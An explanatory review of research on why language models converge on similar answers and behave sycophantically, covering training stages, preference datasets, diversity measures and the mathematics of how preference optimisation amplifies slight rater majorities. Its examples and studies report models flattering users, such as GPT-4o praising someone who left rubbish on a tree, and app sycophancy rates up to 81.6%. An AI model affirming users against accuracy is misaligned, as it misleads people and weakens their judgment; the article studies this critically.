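# Why language models behave alike: training choices or user preference

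## The question and the possible causes

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Rival companies build the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, yet these products behave alike in ways nobody seems to have planned. Researchers have studied two of these habits in particular. Convergence, or homogenisation, is growing similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt or among different models' answers. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or affirming the user when accuracy or sound advice does not warrant it. Either habit could come from how developers built the models or from what users want, and the remedy depends on the cause.

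Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give an example of convergence in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked models for two or three sentences describing a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, which left almost all of the wording open. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from OpenAI in the United States, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The Qwen match is less surprising than the one between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, because one company made both Qwen models.

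*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The human verdict was that the poster was in the wrong, because parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o instead told the poster, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

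### How developers make an assistant, and who decides what

Neither example shows where the behaviour came from. Developers build an assistant in stages, and different people contribute to each one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of these stages as nearly standard across the industry.

A developer first trains a base model only to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. Millions of people wrote this text without a chatbot in mind, but the developer decides what to keep and in what proportions. The base model is not yet an assistant and may respond to a question with more questions. Yang and colleagues had to filter out such replies before scoring the rest. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that training collections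 overrepresent dominant languages and ideologies, and that training then favours frequent patterns over rare ones. If they are right, a base model is already less varied than the people whose writing it was trained on.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers have the most control at this stage because they choose both the questions and the people or models that write the answers. If the example answers tend to open with a compliment, the assistant's answers will too.

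The next stage, preference optimisation, makes preferred answers more likely. A rater compares two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers in the raters' place, and then trains the assistant to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Raters choose between the answers, but the developer recruits the raters, writes their instructions, selects the prompts and sets the optimisation pressure, β, which is how strongly training favours high-reward answers over staying close to the starting model.

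Developers use models as well as people to rate answers, and a model's ratings depend largely on a written rubric. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, so the rubrics don't show how common the problem is. But they do show how a developer could ask for kindness and end up rewarding agreement, without any user being involved.

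Some developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces the behavior that led to correct answers. The score doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but the developer chooses the problems, and the model's manner may change as a side effect.

The developer then puts the model into a product. Interaction design is the set of choices the developer makes around the trained model: the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see), memory of past conversations, feedback buttons, presets and the default model. This is the first stage that users influence directly, through what they ask, what they tell the product about themselves and whether they come back. They can also influence later models, because developers may train the next model on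 feedback from this one, and text that users write with a model's help ends up on the web, where later base models will learn from it.

### Four things that go by the name of user preference

The claim that users prefer agreeable answers can be based on raters' comparisons, feedback clicks, choices between products, or what users endorse on reflection. These kinds of evidence come from different people at different times, and they can conflict.

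Raters' comparisons shape training most directly, but raters are not necessarily users, and the results depend heavily on how the comparison is set up. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena gathers votes from visitors to an open website. Community Alignment asks people in five countries to choose among four answers, to capture diverse values. For each collection, the team calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, this margin was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The prompts and answers also differed between collections, so the raters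 may not account for the whole gap. Still, developers would reach different conclusions about what people want depending on which collection they used.

A thumbs-up click does come from a user, but it rates a single answer, usually with no alternative to compare it with, and only some users click. Someone who acts on bad advice finds out only after the click has been recorded. Users can also approve of single answers but dislike the product. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after public complaints that it was sycophantic.

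Choices between products are stronger evidence of preference because users give something up when they choose, but each product combines many behaviours. A programmer may stay with an assistant because it writes good code and put up with the flattery. Another may never have changed the default assistant. Market share could show that users tolerate a behaviour without showing that they want it.

The hardest preference to observe is the one users would endorse on reflection, meaning what they would choose if they knew how the answers affect them. Experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggest that it can differ from the ratings people give on the spot. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed their actions or did not. Those who got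 the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or repair the conflict in other ways. Participants frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and someone who rates a model highly because it seems impartial has not expressed a preference for flattery.

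That experiment does not settle what users want, however. Each participant used only one kind of model, so nobody chose between the two. It measured participants' intention to return, which they might not have acted on. The experimenters also did not explain the effect to participants and ask whether they would still want the sycophantic model. The results are a reason not to assume that users who rate a model highly would endorse its behavior on reflection, but they do not show that users would reject sycophancy if they understood it.

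The same caution applies whenever one measure of preference is substituted for another. Before using raters' comparisons to predict which product people will choose, or clicks to predict what they will later be glad of, a researcher has to measure both in the same population and find that they agree. Otherwise, a claim that users prefer something may only mean that a crowdworker chose it in one comparison.

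### How sycophancy relates to convergence

Sycophancy and convergence seem at first to be opposites, because a sycophantic model tells different users different things, while convergence means that answers become more alike.

Let P_m(y | x, u) be the probability that model m gives answer y to question x from user u, where u includes whatever the user has revealed about their views or conduct. Models converge when this probability varies little between them for the same question and user. A model is sycophantic when the probability shifts towards what the user would like to hear, further than the facts justify. Models can be both convergent and sycophantic. If every developer's model shifts its answers towards what the user wants to hear in the same way, the models share a disposition that produces different answers for different users.

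Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested for sycophancy by giving models both sides of the same dispute. In one dispute, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother told the story. Each was told they were not in the wrong. The test allowed only two verdicts, so a model that found nobody at fault would also count as sycophantic, and some of the measured rate may be leniency. The researchers combined this measure with three others, such as softening criticism and accepting the user's framing of events. In the consumer apps, the overall rate of sycophantic answers was 57.4% for Gemini, 60.5% for DeepSeek, 63.8% for Claude and 81.6% for ChatGPT. The four apps come from different developers in two countries, and all showed the same tendency to different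 degrees.

Convergence and sycophancy need not have the same cause, and the difference between them affects how to read the evidence. Researchers who compare a model's answers across users may mistake sycophancy for healthy variety, while those who send every model the same question, with no hint of who is asking, may miss it altogether. Convergence threatens to give everybody the same ideas, whereas *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that a model that drifts towards each user's position could form "echo chambers" around individuals.

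### Rival explanations and what they predict

There are five possible explanations. They lead to different predictions, most of which can be tested if a developer has released a checkpoint lineage, the saved versions of one model after each stage of training.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is a main cause |
|---|---|
| Inherited from text | The base model already shows the behaviour, and people writing in the same situation show it about as often. |
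| Introduced by example answers | The behaviour rises sharply between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, and the example answers contain it. |
| Magnified by preference optimisation | The behaviour grows after SFT, and grows more as β rises. Raters lean towards it, if only slightly. |
| Added by product design | One trained model behaves differently when the system prompt, memory or default settings change. |
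| Demanded by users | Users with a real choice pick the behaviour, and keep picking it once they know its effects. |

Inheritance from human writing is the easiest cause to overlook, because a similarity between models looks like a fault in the models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. But the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus. Training may have suppressed the alternatives, or the models may be accurately reproducing a human habit. Nobody knows how often people would choose the river, so the two explanations can't yet be distinguished. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but set it aside because they suspected that language models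 had written most of the submissions. Sycophancy could also be inherited, if people who talk to each other online tend to agree and models have learned that pattern from their text.

Example answers could make rival models alike without any developer intending it. If several companies buy them from the same suppliers, or train on text that another company's model wrote, their assistants will pick up the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data as possible reasons for the overlaps they found, but they could not check because the companies keep their training details private.

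Researchers have usually suspected preference optimisation of causing sycophancy. Yang and colleagues complain that earlier work has rarely tested this explanation against earlier training stages, and they point out that it tends to shift responsibility from developers to users. It does so only partly, because even if raters' choices turn out to be the main cause, the developer chose the raters and the value of β.

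Product design is the only explanation that researchers can examine without access to training. Klem and Peters sent the same prompts to each company's consumer app and to its API, the interface that programmers use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic overall in the app. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app, and the difference was largest on two-sided disputes, where it sided with both parties in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43.0% in the app. The way a company serves its model therefore affects how sycophantic it is, but the comparison doesn't show which feature is responsible, and the effect doesn't always go in the same direction.

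User demand could easily explain sycophancy if most people like to hear that they are right. It explains convergence less easily, since varied tastes should lead to varied models. For demand to explain convergence, users would have to want much the same answers, or developers would have to serve the average taste and neglect the rest. In the second case, the developers' choice to serve the average would be partly the cause.

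More than one of these explanations can be true, so the useful question is how much each contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flatters its users in 20% of answers as a base model, 50% after SFT, 60% after preference optimisation and 66% in the finished product. The differences show when the flattery grew, but they don't establish that text contributed 20 points, examples 30, preferences 10 and design 6, because the stages interact. Preference optimisation works on answers the model already gives, so with cleaner examples it might have added 2 points, or 25, instead of 10. Finding out what would have happened otherwise requires changing the suspected cause and training again.

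The training stage at which a behaviour appears also doesn't show who is responsible for it. A company may write flattering example answers because it expects customers to enjoy them. The flattery would then appear at SFT, before any rater had compared two answers, but it would still be a response to demand, or to the company's guess about demand. To test that guess, researchers have to offer users the alternatives and see which they choose, because checkpoints can't show what users prefer.

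## Measuring how alike the answers are, and how alike people's tastes are

Two models could use the same phrase about iPhone cases by coincidence. To establish convergence, researchers need many answers to many questions, and some idea of how similar the answers ought to be. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) set out a general procedure in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They collect human answers to a set of questions and put the same questions to a model repeatedly. They extract a feature from every answer, such as how positive a book review is, and compare how widely it varies among the human answers and among the model's.

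The questions need to have many good answers, because models can agree on the capital of France simply by being correct. The sampling settings also affect how much the answers vary. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random using those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Raising the temperature makes unlikely text more likely to be drawn, while a setting called top-p discards the least likely options before the draw. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a test at that setting reveals little about the range of answers it can give.

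Researchers also have to compare answers within each model and between models. Ten models could each repeat a single answer, with all ten answers being different. A user would see that variety only by switching between models.

### Three measures and a worked example

The most common measure of how alike answers are is mean pairwise embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a separate model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Researchers average this cosine over all pairs of answers.

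The exact-match rate is the chance that two answers drawn at random are identical. If answer i occurs c_i times among N answers, the rate is Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / [N(N − 1)]. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) applied this formula to character names in stories by 20 models. With an ordinary prompt, two characters drawn from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average.

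Friedman and Dieng introduced the third measure in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The score is calculated from a table of the similarity between every pair of n answers. When the table is divided by n, its eigenvalues, λ_1 to λ_n, add up to 1 and describe how the answers spread over independent directions. The score is exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i). It runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when they are all completely different (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026), so it can be read as the effective number of distinct answers.

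Suppose a model names a tree ten times and says oak seven times, maple twice and baobab once. Of the 45 possible pairs of answers, 21 match on oak and one matches on maple, so the exact-match rate is 22/45, or 49%. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers a similarity of 0, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the three trees: 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The Vendi score is then 2.23, which means the answers are as varied as a collection of slightly more than two equally common trees.

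If an embedding model gives any two different trees a similarity of 0.7 because they are all trees, the mean pairwise similarity is (22 × 1 + 23 × 0.7)/45, or 0.85. More than half the pairs name different trees, but a mean of 0.85 looks like near-total repetition.

### Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

Jiang and colleagues took their queries from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used GPT-4o to sort the queries and found 26,070 with many acceptable answers. Of these, 58% asked for creative writing and 15.2% for brainstorming. They chose 100 that people had confirmed were open-ended. They put these to more than 70 models and analysed 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9.

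When a single model answered the same query 50 times, the mean similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of the Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Among all 1,250 answers to each query, the 50 most alike came from about eight models on average. Min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, made little difference, and 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

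These figures are much higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for randomly paired answers. But those pairs mostly answer different questions, and a slogan for a car wash will differ from a poem about grief whoever writes them. The revised version of the paper says that the random pairs only indicate the scale and are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a fairer baseline in the same data. They measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Half of these pairs scored above 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas, and above 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Depending on the sorting method, 20% or 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore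 remains after the correction, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

The count of eight models falls between two extremes. If the 25 models never produced similar answers, the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has calculated the number for 25 human writers.

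### The One-Word Census

Counting identical words avoids the problem with embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models to name a member of a category in one word, with prompts such as "Name a tree." Testing began in July 2026, and by October the census covered 105 models and 96 prompts, with eight runs of each prompt and no system prompt.

Oak was the answer 95% of the time for trees, as was hammer for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Asked to pick a word, models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Answers varied much more in other categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%. The one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement on trees, because oak was just as dominant when Parikh removed the limit.

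Word frequency alone does not explain the models' answers. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but 92% of the vegetable answers were carrot and only 4 of 828 were potato. If the models had drawn from the answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, the leading answer would have averaged 12% of the total, but it averaged 63%. The less common answers were also alike. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of their answers were mustard.

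Parikh compared the models with people by using published norms in which American undergraduates listed members of categories, counting only each student's first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that the two sources shared. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named oak first among trees. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but the models named it just 3 times in 828.

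Pooling eight answers from each model might exaggerate the difference, since each student counted only once. Parikh therefore counted only each model's most frequent answer in each of the 14 categories with complete human data. The effective number of answers was still lower for models (2.2) than for people (8.9).

The comparison is only rough, because the students wrote lists, did so around 2004, and came from a narrow population. The shared categories also tend to have an obvious leading member. Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of respondent. For example, diamond made up 30% of the models' answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the prompt asked for a precious stone. In the country category, the students agreed far more than the models did, with 66% of them naming the United States.

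Experiments that match models and people more closely support the same conclusion. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. They then gave three models the same tasks and had them play each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Every collection of model metaphors was less varied than every human collection, including the one whose writers had received ideas from an AI. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the variety of people working without AI. The study measured variety with embeddings, but it compared the models with people doing the same task, a baseline that Jiang and colleagues lacked.

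### When the numbers mislead

Answers can be worded differently and still express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using an ordinary prompt and several that asked for originality. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of dimensions in the pooled embeddings, a close relative of the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. A language model then labelled the idea in each answer. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. The most common idea did become somewhat less common, but the embedding measure greatly overstated the increase in the variety of ideas.

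*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The typical model answer covered four themes, while the typical human answer covered only one. But the model answers were more alike, with a mean similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human answers. A reader would therefore get more ideas from a single model answer, but might get more from fifty human answers than from fifty model answers.

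Researchers can also miss repetition if they look only for clichés they already know. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told models to avoid a list of overused character names, such as Elara, the models stopped using those names and started repeating others. The exact-match rate showed this new repetition because it doesn't depend on a list.

More variety may also mean more mistakes. Dong and Yakura made GPT-4o mini's output more varied by raising the temperature to 2.0, but 14.3% of the words it then produced were gibberish. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) found that base models' incorrect attempts at problems were more varied than their correct ones, so training away errors will reduce measured variety even if every correct approach survives. Wu and colleagues found both good and bad narrowing. Models favoured correct and efficient code, which programmers want. But Llama-2-chat wrote overwhelmingly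 positive reviews of books that human readers had received very differently.

Models can even be too varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) gave four small models descriptions of survey respondents and asked them to choose an answer as that kind of person would. They then divided each model's exact-match rate by the rate among people answering the same question. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than they are. Three of the models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to the human level.

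The same models then wrote computer programs. Whole programs rarely match exactly, so the researchers compared their structure instead. Median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Programs from both Gemma models were less varied than those from human programmers, and programs from both Qwen models were more varied.

Training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. In the surveys, about 3,000 examples were enough to bring every model's median within 10% of the human level, although training on a small number of examples at first made Qwen3.5-2B's answers much narrower. The researchers also proved that the difference between the human and model rates can't exceed √KL(p‖q), where p is the distribution of human answers, q is the model's, and KL measures how badly the model predicts the human answers. A model that predicts them well enough therefore can't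 be far too narrow or far too varied. The models had 2 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial assistants, but the results show that imitating examples doesn't necessarily narrow a model's answers.

### Whether people's tastes are as uniform

The first test is to compare the variety in people's preferences with the variety in models' answers. If people's tastes vary more than the answers do, shared taste alone cannot explain why the answers are so alike.

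Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to their queries. For 50 of the queries, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. For the other 12,500 judgments, people compared ten pairs of answers per query, again with 25 people for each pair. People often disagreed about which answer was better. Some of that disagreement may be indifference or carelessness, but people don't seem to share a single taste.

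Reward models' scores matched people's ratings of these answers poorly. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores of six reward models with the average human rating. The closest-matching model had a correlation of 0.462 over all 750 answers (1 would be perfect agreement), and 0.351 after the researchers removed answers with unusually high or low ratings. Correlations were also substantially lower for the answers that people disagreed about most.

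The first drop is partly arithmetic, because any correlation tends to shrink when the remaining answers are closer in quality. But the low starting point is itself a problem, because if people like several answers equally and the reward model scores one higher, training will favour it even though people don't prefer it.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in samples chosen to represent the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and picked the best of four answers to each. Most of the requests tested one of two differences that researchers have found in values worldwide, either between secular, rational values and traditional, religious ones or between self-expression and survival (economic and physical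 security). Two of the four answers took opposite sides, one was balanced, and one was a standard answer from the model Llama 3.3.

Within every country, people's choices varied widely along both dimensions. The researchers then gave 21 models the same requests in English, and almost all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model, on average 15% of the sets included at least one traditional answer and 30% included at least one survival answer.

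The models could write the missing answers. When the researchers asked a model for four responses representing diverse values, without saying which values, those figures rose to 60% and 53%. The narrowness therefore comes largely from default behaviour, meaning how a model responds when the user has not asked for a particular style or viewpoint.

The survey probably overstates how much people differ. Each person's score came from at most 20 choices, so some of the spread is chance, while the models' scores were averaged over all the requests. The main analysis also left out every choice of the standard Llama answer, so it didn't count the times people preferred a model's default. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Still, chance variation in people's scores can't explain why the models' English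 answers fell so consistently on one side.

These results also cast doubt on evidence from raters. Raters can choose only among the answers they see, and developers usually generate those answers with models. If all four answers are secular, someone who wants a religious one cannot choose it, and the data will make people's tastes look more alike than they are. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PRISM, a public preference dataset with answers from 21 models. Standard training methods did poorly at learning either dimension of values from it, but did much better when the answers came from a single model that the researchers had asked for diverse answers.

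Shared taste therefore can't fully explain why models answer alike, at least on values. Demand could still produce uniform answers if developers serve the most common taste, because always giving the most popular answer can satisfy more users than varying it. Suppose 40% of users want answer A, 30% want B and 30% want C. A model that always gives A satisfies 40% of them, while a model that varies its answers in the same proportions satisfies only 34% (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34). But that strategy should have put the 21 models near the middle of the values scale, where people's scores peaked in Zhang and colleagues' survey, and the models were well to one side of it.

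## How optimising for preferences magnifies a small preference

A model can give the same answer almost every time even if the raters who shaped it were nearly evenly split. This can happen without any error in training, because the objective developers normally use turns a small majority among raters into a large majority among the model's answers. The same arithmetic applies to sycophancy, and it helps distinguish the raters' contribution from the developers'.

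### From comparisons to rewards

RLHF needs a score for every answer, but raters only choose between answers. Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

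If two answers have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. In general, the reward gap r_A − r_B is log[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability that a rater prefers A. If 55% of raters prefer A, the gap is log(55/45), or about 0.20. If 80% prefer A, the gap is about 1.39.

### What training maximises

The developer then trains the model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it began. Let π_0(y) be the probability that the starting model, usually the SFT checkpoint, gives answer y to a certain prompt. Let π(y) be the probability after training. The objective is to maximise

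average reward − (1/β) × KL(π‖π_0)

Here, KL is the average of log[π(y)/π_0(y)] over the new model's answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as answers that were rare before training become more common. A larger β makes this penalty smaller.

Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give only the highest-scoring answer. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out. With the penalty, the best possible model is

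π*(y) = π_0(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(βr) and then rescales.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a short proof that π* maximises the objective. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives r(y) = (1/β) × (log[π*(y)/π_0(y)] + log Z). Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into (1/β) × [log Z − KL(π‖π*)]. Training cannot change Z, and KL is never negative, so the objective is highest when KL(π‖π*) is zero, which happens only when π = π*. DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF.

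Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes Z:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_0(A)/π_0(B)] × e^(β(r_A − r_B))

The reward gap is in the exponent, so small gaps can have large effects. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and 55% of raters prefer A. At β = 1, the trained model gives A 55% of the time, matching the raters. Setting β = 10 raises the odds of 55 to 45 to the tenth power, or 7.4 to 1, so the model gives A 88% of the time. At β = 20, it gives A 98% of the time.

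| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Developers typically choose values of β between 10 and 100, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). That paper, like many others, uses β for the inverse quantity, so it gives the range as 0.01 to 0.1. The table assumes that rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

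### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Slocum and colleagues prove that the ideal model over-represents the majority whenever raters disagree and β is above 1. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A to B. The reward model learns by minimising log loss, a penalty that is smallest when the predicted probability equals the true one. A perfectly trained reward model therefore predicts p exactly, which means that e^(r_A) and e^(r_B) stand in the ratio p to 1 − p. Putting that ratio into the solution gives

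π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_0(A)/π_0(B)] × [p/(1 − p)]^β

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model matches the raters' split only at β = 1. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and β is 10, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

The proof extends to more than two answers if preferences fit a version of Bradley-Terry for many options, where p is the share of people who like an answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the starting model gave the four answers equally often, the trained model would recommend the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time at β = 10.

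They found a sign of this sharpening in a real model. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared an SFT checkpoint of Mistral-7B with a version they had trained further with DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated, meaning the probabilities it gave its answers were a poorer guide to how often it was right.

Magnifying the majority preference is useful when the minority is mistaken. If 80% of raters recognise the correct answer, a model that reproduced their split would be wrong 20% of the time. Raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error, which a high β filters out much as a majority vote would. But a high β also suppresses sincere differences in taste, because the formula treats them the same way as errors.

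Slocum and colleagues apply the same argument to wording. People rarely care which of two synonyms a writer uses, yet the theory predicts that a trained model will pick one nearly every time. This requires either a noticeable preference or a very high β. As the table shows, when people are split 51 to 49, the model picks the preferred word only 60% of the time at β = 10. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two answers earn exactly equal rewards, training doesn't change the starting odds between them at any β.

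### Familiarity as a tiebreaker

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the tiebreaker is familiarity. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Raters with this typicality bias would favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. The researchers therefore write the reward as

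r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_0(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality, log π_0 measures how typical the answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_0(y)^(1 + αβ) × e^(βr_true(y))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". (The paper has 1 + α/β, because its β is the inverse of the one here.) For equally good answers the last factor is the same, so training raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. With an illustrative bias of 0.5 and β = 10, the power is 6. If the starting model told one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time, the trained model would tell them about 92% and 8% of the time.

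To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when predictability was measured with the base model of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more predictable than the other answer than when it was one standard deviation less predictable.

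These estimates can't go straight into the exponent because the researchers measured predictability as an average per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer, but for a long answer the same estimate implies a much smaller α. Working from the odds of winning is safer. When the researchers used Llama to measure predictability, an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had 1.42 times the odds of winning. At β = 10, the ideal model would multiply that answer's odds of appearing by 1.42^10, or about 33.

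Answers with equal correctness scores can also differ in quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cautions that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so some raters may have marked down factually correct answers for clumsy writing. The evidence for the bias from other datasets is weaker still. Across four other preference datasets and five base models, the preferred answer was the more predictable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, and these comparisons didn't control for correctness. GPT-4 was the rater in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback.

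Replacing human judges with models is unlikely to remove the bias. According to research reviewed in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes what it prefers as a judge.

Typicality bias makes each model repeat itself, but it makes rival models alike only if they start with the same favourites. Suppose two starting models choose between the same two jokes. One tells the first joke 60% of the time and the other tells it 55% of the time, so their jokes match 51% of the time. Raising the probabilities to the sixth power increases this to 73%. But if the second model had told the second joke 55% of the time, the match rate would have fallen from 49% to 27%. Models that learned from much the same web text probably share many favourites, in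 which case preference training would amplify an existing similarity.

### How a lean towards agreement becomes sycophancy

To apply the formula to sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief. They let A(y) equal 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. They then prove that optimisation changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

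Preference optimisation increases sycophancy on a prompt if and only if the covariance over the starting model's answers is positive, meaning that agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in the rate of agreement is approximately

β × q(1 − q) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where q is how often the starting model agrees. Under weak optimisation, then, the direction depends only on which kind of answer earns more on average.

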